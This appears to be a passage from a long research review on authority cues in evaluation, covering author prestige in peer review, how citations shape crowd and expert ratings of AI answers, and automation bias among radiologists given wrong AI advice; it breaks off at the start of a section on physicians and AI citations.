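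Showing authors' names does not always help those at the top. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews an experiment by Rebecca Blank (1991) on about 1,500 submissions to the *American Economic Review*. The journal accepted 14.1% of papers when reviewers could see the authors' names and 10.6% when they could not. Authors from the top five departments did about equally well either way. The largest differences were for authors from universities ranked just below those and from outside American academia, although most of these subgroup estimates were imprecise.

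### Whether reputation is fair evidence

A reviewer can't rerun the study she is judging, so an author's record may give her information that the manuscript does not. According to *Factors affecting time to publication in information science*, the sociologist Robert Merton observed that other scientists have already judged an eminent researcher's past work. Card and DellaVigna (2020), whose study Huber and colleagues discuss, found that papers submitted to four economics journals by prominent authors later received more citations than other papers. Based on a survey of economists, they rejected the explanation that the extra citations were a product of fame. They concluded that reviewers and editors were holding prolific authors to a higher standard, which is the opposite of what happened with Smith's paper.

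The manuscript was identical, so its quality cannot explain the difference in reviews. But reviewers did not know that other versions existed, and each had to judge a paper whose lasting value was uncertain. Smith really was an author, so by Bayes' rule his name could reasonably have raised a reviewer's estimate of the paper. The rejection rate was 26 points lower with Smith's name than with no name. That drop is a cue effect, but how much of it is deference depends on how much a name should still count after someone has read the whole paper.

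Reputation should count for less on questions that reviewers can answer from the paper itself, such as whether the data support the conclusions, yet Smith's name had a large effect there too. The editor usually also knows who wrote the paper. If three reviewers have each allowed for reputation in their reports and the editor then does so again, the same evidence is counted four times.

If the defence is right, reviews written with names visible should also be better at identifying good work. A conference experiment by Pleskac and others (2025), which Boudreau describes in detail, tested this by giving each of 530 abstracts both single-blind and double-blind reviews. When names were visible, scores rose by about 0.19 standard deviations for each step up in the co-authors' average seniority. But these scores predicted eventual publication no better than the double-blind scores did, and neither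 set predicted the quality of the talks or their attendance. The test on talks is weak because it covered only the 108 submissions accepted as talks, all of which had scored well. Still, if seniority had been valuable information, it should have given the single-blind scores some advantage in predicting publication.

Names might also do harm by persuading reviewers to check less carefully. An experiment at the *British Medical Journal* by Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), also included in Boudreau's review, gives some reason to doubt this. The editors inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. They found about two errors on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names, but those who could not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. The experiment did not vary how famous the authors were, and reviewers who found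 only about two of the eight errors could not have found many fewer.

### What novices do with an earlier verdict

Huber and colleagues recruited people who had recently published in finance journals. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) studied beginners in *Prior and Prejudice*, though the cue was a previous committee's decision, not an author's name. The participants were 133 master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities. Each reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers. A random half learned from a checklist on the first page that NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, had rejected the paper.

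Reviewers who saw this notice gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also rated quality, clarity and significance lower, but the difference in originality ratings was not statistically significant. They were no less confident in their scores than the other reviewers.

A rejection by NeurIPS is some evidence against a paper, but not strong evidence. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at the same conference, which suggested that a second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had accepted. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the novices may have deferred to a group they took to be more experienced, but they also list anchoring and the tendency to look for faults one already expects. The students were competing for an invitation to review for another major conference, and some may also have thought that agreeing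 with NeurIPS was the safer way to look competent. Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment had no senior reviewers for comparison, and it did not test whether an earlier acceptance would raise novices' scores.

### Whether junior reviewers are more impressed

No published experiment seems to have been designed mainly to compare how novice and senior reviewers respond to a prestigious name, though two of the experiments above included this comparison as a secondary check. According to *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, the role of the reviewer's own prestige has been studied less than that of the author's.

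Huber and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the names on recommendations depended on how often the reviewer had been cited. The result was the same when they measured experience by academic age. However, the margin of error is wide. For two reviewers half the citation ranking apart, the data are compatible with Smith's name having no effect on one of them or twice the usual effect. The sample also excluded anyone who had not yet published in the field. Nielsen and colleagues planned a similar test for scientific rank before collecting their data and found no difference by rank, but prestige had almost no overall effect in their study, so there was little effect for rank to change.

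Juniors could even be less susceptible to some names, because a name only influences people who recognise it. In the finance experiment, more experienced researchers were somewhat keener to accept an invitation that mentioned Smith, perhaps because more of them knew who he was. A phrase such as "according to a Nobel laureate" doesn't depend on recognition, because it states the person's status.

There is better evidence that status affects how people respond to fellow reviewers. In an experiment by Misha Teplitskiy and others, faculty at American medical schools scored research proposals and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. They changed their scores 47% of the time. Very highly cited reviewers did so 24% less often than the rest, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*. These reviewers may have been more stubborn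 or had better grounds for their first opinion.

### Why fear plays little part

Smith never learned who the reviewers were, so he could not have punished them for rejecting his paper or favoured them for accepting it. Huber and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers assumed a distinguished author had written a good paper, which would mean they changed their beliefs rather than submitted to his rank. A reviewer who rejects an AI output that cites her employer's policy has more to fear, because her employer can see the decision.

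Reviewers' identities matter when colleagues can see them. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, split the reviewers at an artificial intelligence conference into two groups of 289. In one group, people discussing the same paper could see each other's names. They counted students and postdocs as junior, and professors and professional researchers as senior, so the comparison between junior and senior reviewers mixes rank with experience.

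On papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's original score 50% of the time when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. It was closest to a junior reviewer's score 25% and 29% of the time, respectively, and the remaining papers were ties. Junior reviewers posted about as many comments in both groups, but they may have deferred to colleagues because they feared them or thought those colleagues knew better. In a later survey, reviewers in the two groups said they were about equally comfortable disagreeing with others. This is slight evidence against fear, but fewer than a quarter of the reviewers replied.

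## Citations in AI answers rated by crowds and by researchers

One randomised experiment and several analyses of votes suggest that members of the public often don't check the citations in AI answers, while researchers who judge scientific answers do seem to notice bad ones. Reviewers can check a citation by opening the source, but they can't easily check whether a manuscript's famous author deserves the benefit of the doubt. If people routinely opened the sources, citations to irrelevant pages wouldn't improve an AI answer's ratings.

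### Adding citations to a finished answer

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the study's website cut them to three sentences and added the citations as bracketed numbers. Moving the mouse over a number showed a web address. Some participants got valid citations, meaning the top results of a Google search on the text of the answer. Others got random citations, taken from searches on earlier participants' questions.

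Because the answer already existed when the website looked for sources, the citations could not have improved it. A system that searches before it writes may find more to cite and also more to say, which makes the effect of its citations hard to isolate. Here the gap in average trust is close to a pure cue effect. (The questions differed between groups, but random assignment should have evened that out. Cited answers also took slightly longer to appear.)

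| Citations shown | Number of ratings | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

One citation raised average trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, but the difference between one and five was not significant. Participants trusted answers to factual questions more than answers to other questions by a similar amount, about 0.37 points. Average trust was already close to 8 without citations, which left limited room for it to rise.

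Random citations earned 0.27 points less trust than valid ones in a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. The same regression puts the advantage of random citations over no citations at only 0.13 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust. The regression also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people. If a fifth of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, the correct standard errors would be about 1.7 times the published ones. The benefit of having citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between valid and random citations would not.

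Participants rarely checked the citations, moving the mouse over one in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Without doing this, they could not tell a random citation from a valid one, since both appeared only as numbers. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. To produce the whole 0.27-point gap through checked answers alone, random citations would have had to lower their trust ratings by nearly three points. Ratings did not fall significantly after a check, so there is no clear sign that spotting an irrelevant source made participants distrust later answers. Some of the gap is therefore probably a chance difference between the 110 people who saw valid citations and the 87 who saw random ones.

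The average of 7.55 is also slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, though not significantly (p = 0.38). This could mean that checking removes the benefit of an irrelevant citation. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its sources and would probably have rated it low anyway. An experiment that made a random half of participants open the sources could separate these explanations. It would need a stricter definition of checking, because here a mouse movement counted even though it revealed only an address. Accidental movements may partly explain why 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations "checked" at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

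Ding and colleagues did not test whether the answers were right, so their experiment cannot show that citations lead people to accept errors. Participants also had nothing at stake, unlike a physician who acts on cited advice.

### How to read a Bradley-Terry coefficient

Most other evidence on citations comes from pairwise votes on public platforms, where people ask their own questions and don't know which models wrote the answers. Analysts usually summarise such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$. The chance that model A's answer beats model B's depends on the difference in strength:

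$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Voters may also respond to features such as length and formatting. To separate these from the rest of a model's appeal, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for each feature:

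$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

Here $z$ measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on the feature. The Bradley-Terry coefficient $\gamma$ is the feature's weight in the log-odds of winning. LMSYS, the group that created the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, used this method to adjust its ranking for length and formatting. After the adjustment, the small model Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

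The size of a coefficient means little until one knows the scale of $z$. If the two answers have values $f_A$ and $f_B$ on a feature, LMSYS starts from the ratio

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Nine citations against three give a ratio of 0.5, and so do three against one. LMSYS then normalises the ratio but doesn't explain how. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation across all votes, which lets analysts compare features with different spreads.

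On Search Arena, a voting platform for AI systems that search the web, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. Suppose two models are equally strong, and one answer has a citation advantage of one standard deviation. Its chance of winning is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.209}} \approx 0.552,$$

or 55 votes in 100 instead of 50. If the coefficient applied to the ratio before normalisation, nine citations against three would give a 52.6% chance of winning.

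The effect is modest either way, but a model that always cites more gets the advantage in every vote. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, 0.209 equals about 36 points. Arena (2026), which runs the platform, published a ranking on 29 January based on 183,043 votes, in which first place led fifth by 35 points.

The coefficient $\gamma$ does not measure the effect of citations alone, because nobody added citations to otherwise identical answers. If good models generally cite more, the model strengths $\beta$ account for their quality, so $\gamma$ depends mainly on cases where a model cites more or less than it usually does. But a successful web search can give a model both more to cite and a better answer. LMSYS raises the same concern about length, which may be correlated with quality in ways that the regression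 cannot detect.

### Web users and scientific researchers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes that the platform had collected between March and May 2025. Anyone could vote without logging in, and users asked their own questions and could click on the citations in the answers. The coefficient for citation count was similar to the 0.234 that Arena had earlier found in the first 7,000 votes. That earlier coefficient remained significant when the analysis also included answer length and the kinds of websites cited.

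Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the citations had to support the answer. They used a language model to break each answer in about 780 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *SciArena* with 3,000 votes on answers to scientific questions, but put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category.

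| Feature | Coefficient on Search Arena | Coefficient on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | (Included above) |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On Search Arena, a model with one standard deviation more supporting citations than an equally strong opponent would have a 57% chance of winning, up from 50%. The same increase in irrelevant citations would have the same effect. On SciArena, extra supporting citations would raise the chance to 54%, while extra bad ones would lower it to 46%.

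We would expect the Search Arena result if few users opened the sources, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. But the result may understate how much users care about relevance. Miroyan and colleagues found that some of the irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, and others were attached to claims that differed only subtly from the source. A user who glanced at such a page could easily think it supported the answer. Mistakes by the classifying model would also make the two coefficients more alike, because each category would contain some citations that belonged in the other.

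In Search Arena, citations to technology sites, community platforms and social media were associated with more votes, and citations to Wikipedia with fewer. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. In Arena's earlier analysis, citations to government, university and academic sites had no significant effect. Users don't seem to have been deferring to prestigious institutions. They may take a citation as a sign that the system has looked something up, without caring much who published the page.

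The layout of the citations made little difference. The platform randomly showed some answers with the AI provider's own citation format and others with a standard one. In the first 7,000 votes, the standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 51%. The later, larger analysis found no significant effect.

SciArena's first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training before they started. They asked about things like the state of research in a field or the challenges a method faces. Both models in a pair received the same passages from scientific papers, and the platform showed their answers in plain text. When a second researcher with a similar background judged the same pair, they agreed with the first 82% of the time. On Search Arena, experts agreed with the original user on 68% of a small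 sample, excluding ties. Some of that disagreement is natural, since only the user knew why they had asked the question.

### More citations or more sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes and found that an answer's chance of winning fell by about 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3) for each standard deviation of extra citations. The chance rose by 1.8 points (0.1 to 3.5) for each standard deviation of extra diversity in the answer's sources. The original SciArena analysis instead found a positive coefficient for citation count, 0.039, equivalent to a gain of about 1 point.

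The two analyses measure different things. Hou and colleagues define diversity as the Shannon entropy of the citations,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but its diversity is still 2. If it cites one source five times and the other three once each, it also has eight citations, but its diversity falls to about 1.55.

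With diversity held fixed, extra citations are mostly repeated references to the same sources. Researchers may find the repetition tiresome, or they may dislike answers that rely on a few papers. The original SciArena analysis did not control for diversity, so its coefficient combines the positive effect of new sources with the negative effect of repetition.

That can't be the whole explanation, because raising both citations and diversity by one standard deviation would still lower the chance of winning by 1.8 points. Hou and colleagues also controlled for the length of each answer and for how much content it had that the other answer lacked. This unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. An answer with more citations often covers more ground, so an analysis without these controls would attribute some of the effect of the extra content to the citations. If citations, diversity,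 unique content and length all rose by one standard deviation, their estimates would add up to a gain of 1.2 points, close to the original result. These features don't all rise together by the same amount, so the match is partly luck, but it shows how both results can be right.

The original coefficient may also be mostly noise. If it comes from the same 3,000 votes as the coefficients for supporting and bad citations, its standard error is roughly 0.04, as large as the coefficient. The coefficients of 0.155 and −0.154 are about four times that size. The analyses also differed in how they handled ties. Zhao and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each model, while Hou and colleagues left ties out. The later analysis used a mixed-effects model, which allows the effects to vary between pairs of models, subjects and types of question.

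Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller collection of scientific questions with 169 usable comparisons by PhD-level annotators. The chance of winning rose by 11.7 points per standard deviation of diversity and fell by 6.5 points per standard deviation of citation count, although the interval for citation count only just excludes zero. Some answers had numbered citations that did not match the reference list, and the chance of winning fell by 10 points (3 to 17) per standard deviation of such mismatches. The annotators had evidently looked at the references closely enough to notice the mismatches, although spotting a missing entry takes no knowledge of the field.

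None of the four language models that judged the same pairs penalised mismatches significantly. They couldn't open the sources, but detecting a mismatch required only the text and the reference list, which they had. They did react to some other faults. All four became less likely to choose an answer when Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in the titles it cited. A developer who replaces researchers with model judges may therefore lose some checks on citations but keep others.

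### Whether expertise explains the difference

Expertise may explain why researchers penalised bad citations and web users did not, but the two platforms differed in other ways, and neither analysis compared people with more and less expertise on the same answers. SciArena's citations gave an author and a year, so a doctoral student may recognise a paper and remember its findings without opening it, while somebody comparing laptops is unlikely to know what a particular web page says.

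The hour of training the researchers received could explain some of the difference. Even a short session can make people pay attention to something they would otherwise skip, and web users might have done better after the same hour.

Topic may matter too. The most common subjects on Search Arena were technology comparisons, market analysis and entertainment characters, where a poor citation can seem harmless. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 annotators judged which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. They chose medical sentences over those from each of seven other categories in 57% to 76% of comparisons. On Search Arena, the number of citations had the largest effect when users asked for analysis and no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance.

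Access to the sources is a weaker explanation, because people on both platforms could open them. The researchers may have opened them more often, but neither analysis measured this.

Differences in how the systems found their sources are a more serious alternative to expertise as an explanation. On Search Arena, each system did its own search, so an answer with many citations may have come from a wider search and contained more information. Perplexity's sonar-pro model won 63.9% of its votes when it retrieved a large amount of web content and 57.6% with a medium amount. Users may have preferred better-informed answers regardless of the citations. Irrelevant citations would then correlate with votes only because wider searches produce more of them. On SciArena, both models worked from the same passages, which largely rules out this effect.

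SciArena's uniform format can also make its coefficients smaller. All the models followed the same instructions, so their answers probably differed less in length and number of citations. One standard deviation is then a smaller difference in words or citations, and the coefficient shrinks even if voters are just as easily swayed. This might explain part of the drop from 0.209 to 0.039 for citation count, but it can't turn a positive effect into a negative one.

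The penalty for bad citations therefore needs another explanation, and the researchers' knowledge or training seems the most likely one. But they may have been reacting to the claims rather than the citations. If an answer misreports what a paper found, its claim is wrong as well as its citation, and a researcher who knew the field could reject it for its content without looking at the reference. When Zhao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which models had done badly, conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common kinds of failure.

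All 102 of SciArena's first voters were graduate students, who were junior in rank but knew their subjects. Their votes suggest that low rank alone doesn't make people accept bad citations, at least when the cited authors have no power over them.

A better test of expertise would give both groups the same answers. Wu and Aji did this in *Style Over Substance*, comparing crowd workers and experts on answers with deliberate flaws. A version for citations would keep the answers fixed, randomly replace supporting citations with irrelevant ones, and give some of the crowd workers an hour of training. If the trained workers penalised irrelevant citations as much as the experts did, a pipeline owner could train reviewers to check citations instead of hiring specialists.

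## Wrong advice given to junior and senior doctors

SciArena's first voters were all graduate students, so their votes could not show how seniority affects a reviewer's response to a bad answer. Studies of doctors can show this, because hospitals have people at every stage of training doing the same task, and researchers can give them wrong advice and see who accepts it. Most of these studies vary whether the advice is right but not its apparent source, so they measure how well doctors resist a mistake, not how they respond to an authority cue.

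### Planted errors in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean stronger suspicion of cancer. The supposed AI also suggested a category. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

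| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. When they were wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for between two and three of the 12 mammograms on average, and very experienced radiologists for between five and six. Because there were only five very experienced radiologists, the gap of 26 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 39.

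Moderate experience made little difference to accuracy, but it did reduce bias when the suggested category was too high. On a score of how strongly such suggestions biased the reader, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

This is evidence that experience affects how often people follow wrong advice, but not of a cue effect, because every radiologist thought the suggestions came from the same AI. To test for a cue effect, Dratsch and colleagues would have had to show some radiologists the same wrong categories under a different label or no label. An inexperienced radiologist may have followed the AI because it impressed her, or because she couldn't choose between two neighbouring categories and had no other help.

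The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% also overstates the harm of wrong suggestions if readers take it as a comparison with radiologists working alone. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, which presumably helped some radiologists avoid mistakes. The fall therefore includes both the loss of that help and the harm of being misled.

The figures also don't carry over to ordinary screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and had a high error rate. It also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which radiologists had AI support. The radiologists with support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. A system that is usually right can do a lot of good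 on average even if its users are poor at catching its mistakes.

### How much experience protects

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much sharper difference between junior and senior trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with two specialists' judgement and one with an estimate that differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random, so the wrong estimates can't have fallen mainly on the harder cases.

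Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In malignant cases, where a wrong estimate made the cancer look less dangerous, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years recommended the right step in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong, a difference of one case in 75.

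The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median rating of 1, so they could tell something was wrong. Early-stage residents gave the wrong estimates a median of 3 and the right ones a median of 4. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates but still made the wrong recommendation in more than half of those cases. This suggests they were unable to resolve their doubts more than it suggests obedience, since an obedient resident would have had low confidence in the estimate and followed it anyway.

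Two more years of residency gave almost complete protection here, while 15 years of practice did not in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. This may be because the tasks were different. The written cases described each lump or shadow in words, so a resident who knew the rules could compare the description with the AI's percentage. A radiologist reading a mammogram first has to find the abnormality and decide what it is. The wrong estimates in the written cases were also far from the right ones. Every advanced resident had completed a placement in breast radiology too, so the protection may have come from that training rather than from seniority itself.

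Senior readers do miss smaller errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who took a real system's recommendations on 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of them by one category. When the AI's recommendation came first, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered ones in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two people, so the gap alone is weak evidence, but 30% is a high rate for experts. Seeing the mammogram before the recommendation did not help much. Across all six radiologists, the AI's advice misled them in 36.1% of altered cases when it came first and 33.9% when it came second.

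Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, on 20 scans. Commercial software had raised false alarms on ten of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart, so the study has the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

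Three of the radiologists were residents with at most a year of experience in brain imaging. Without the software, they rated the harmless spots as certainly normal 19 times out of 30. When they saw the software's false alarms, they did so only seven times, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. Three experienced neuroradiologists rated the spots as certainly normal 19 times out of 30 both with and without the software. But the residents also had the most to gain from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, whereas the neuroradiologists found 94% without it. If a hospital took the software away from its residents to protect them from false alarms, they would miss more real aneurysms.

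Comments from the radiologists in this study suggest, as few other findings do, that deference can have causes other than low skill. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding because of the legal risk, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. Someone in this position acts on the output without believing it, much as Milgram's participants continued while objecting. The AI has no rank, but a record that it flagged something can be used against the person who ignored it. A junior reviewer whose employer logs every rejection might reason the same way.

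In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents reconsider 2,230 of their own readings using a commercial AI tool, with no planted errors. The residents changed the category in only 216 cases (9.7%), and agreement with a panel of experts improved modestly. They could see their first answers while they reconsidered, which may have made them reluctant to change them, and no comparison group reconsidered without AI. Few studies measure deference as directly as this one. Whenever residents changed a category, they had to give a reason on a form, and one of the three options was "trust in AI over initial judgment".

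Experience may also reduce reliance on AI partly by raising self-confidence. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants who believed more in their own ability relied less on the AI, as did those with more experience. The two effects are hard to separate. A long record of correct diagnoses gives a pathologist good reason to trust her judgment, but she may also trust it because she never learned of her mistakes.

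### Cancers that the AI missed

All of the errors described so far were visible suggestions that a reader could question. An AI can also be wrong by failing to flag something, and experienced readers seem vulnerable to that too.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 normal cases that it wrongly flagged.

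For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. The unaided round always came first, so practice or memory of the cases should, if anything, have helped in the second round. The result resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's flight simulation, where students overlooked events that their automated aid had failed to flag.

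Eye-tracking showed that, on these cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. But the difference is only about 6%, which seems too small to explain why detections fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

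False alarms had the opposite effect from what Kim and colleagues saw in their residents. On normal cases that the AI flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers wrongly recalled fewer women when they could see the false alarm. One possible reason is that the system scored each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with the AI's marks in view. They may have taken a score of 35% as reassurance, in which case they were still relying on the AI and it happened to help.

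An unmarked area has no citation, credential or official tone, so the fall from 71% to 39% shows how much a reviewer's work can change when the only authority cue is knowing that an AI has already looked. But Taib and colleagues had no junior readers for comparison, the readers had little experience working with AI, and the test set contained far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic.

### The same advice from an AI or a radiologist

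Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, varied the apparent source of advice. They showed physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but some physicians read that they came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The experiment included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

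The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as often. The other physicians' ratings showed no significant difference. So asking reviewers how much they trust an AI isn't enough to find out whether they defer to it.

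This null result is weaker evidence against cue effects than it appears, for two reasons. First, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that one label roughly doubled a radiologist's odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the other. Second, both labels were authority cues, because each source was described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". No group received the advice without a source, so the experiment could not measure the effect of authority itself. If both labels raised acceptance by the same amount, it would have shown no difference between them.

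Many physicians never rejected wrong advice.

| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Rejected both | 28.26% | 17.32% |
| Followed one | 44.20% | 40.94% |

Two wrong suggestions are too few to show that the people in the first row are a susceptible type, as Gaube and colleagues call them. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, about 25% would accept both, 25% would reject both and 50% would accept one, which is close to what happened. The overall rates are more reliable. Radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians about 62%. These are undercorrection rates, and they may understate how often the physicians were wrong, because the scoring counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, whatever diagnosis the physician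 proposed instead.

The gap between 50% and 62% reflects training in a particular task. An emergency physician is not junior to a radiologist in rank, and may have been in practice for longer. Within each group, none of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Among the radiologists, more experience was associated with higher overall accuracy.

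### When the label made a difference

Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 223 physicians (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). The advice carried the same two labels, but this time it was all correct. In half of each physician's cases, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the abnormality.

Physicians who thought the advice came from an AI were more likely to reach the right diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.10 (95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). Since the advice was always right, this means they accepted it more often. For a non-radiologist shown no arrows, the model-estimated chance of a correct diagnosis was about 85% when the advice carried the radiologist's name and 92% when it carried the AI label.

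The odds ratio of 2.10 applies only to advice without arrows. Multiplying it by the model's odds ratio for the combination of arrows and the AI label gives about 1.2 for advice with arrows. Physicians may have relied on the source less when they could see what the advice was based on, but the combination term was not statistically significant, so the difference may be chance. When Gaube and colleagues analysed radiologists and other physicians separately, the label raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in each group, and neither increase was significant.

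The label did not change how highly physicians rated the advice, although the paper's abstract says they rated AI advice higher. But radiologists were 0.32 points more confident (on a seven-point scale) in their own diagnoses when the advice seemed to come from an AI. Perhaps they saw agreement from an AI as more independent confirmation than agreement from another radiologist.

Physicians in the earlier experiment had seen wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. Ratings from the two samples fit this idea. For correct advice without arrows, the average rating of the "AI" was 4.96 when some of its other advice was wrong and 5.28 when all of it was right. The supposed radiologist's rating was nearly the same in both cases, at 5.28 and 5.26. The samples were different physicians in different years, so the comparison is only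 suggestive.

An AI label may therefore increase acceptance until users notice a mistake, though neither experiment tested this directly. The label is useful if it makes physicians follow good advice more often, but it would be a problem if it also made them accept more wrong advice. The follow-up can't show whether it would, because it included no wrong advice.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

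*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors who had to read the evidence behind an AI's answer. One explanation for the crowd workers' trust in irrelevant citations was that the workers rarely looked at them, but that explanation doesn't apply to these doctors.

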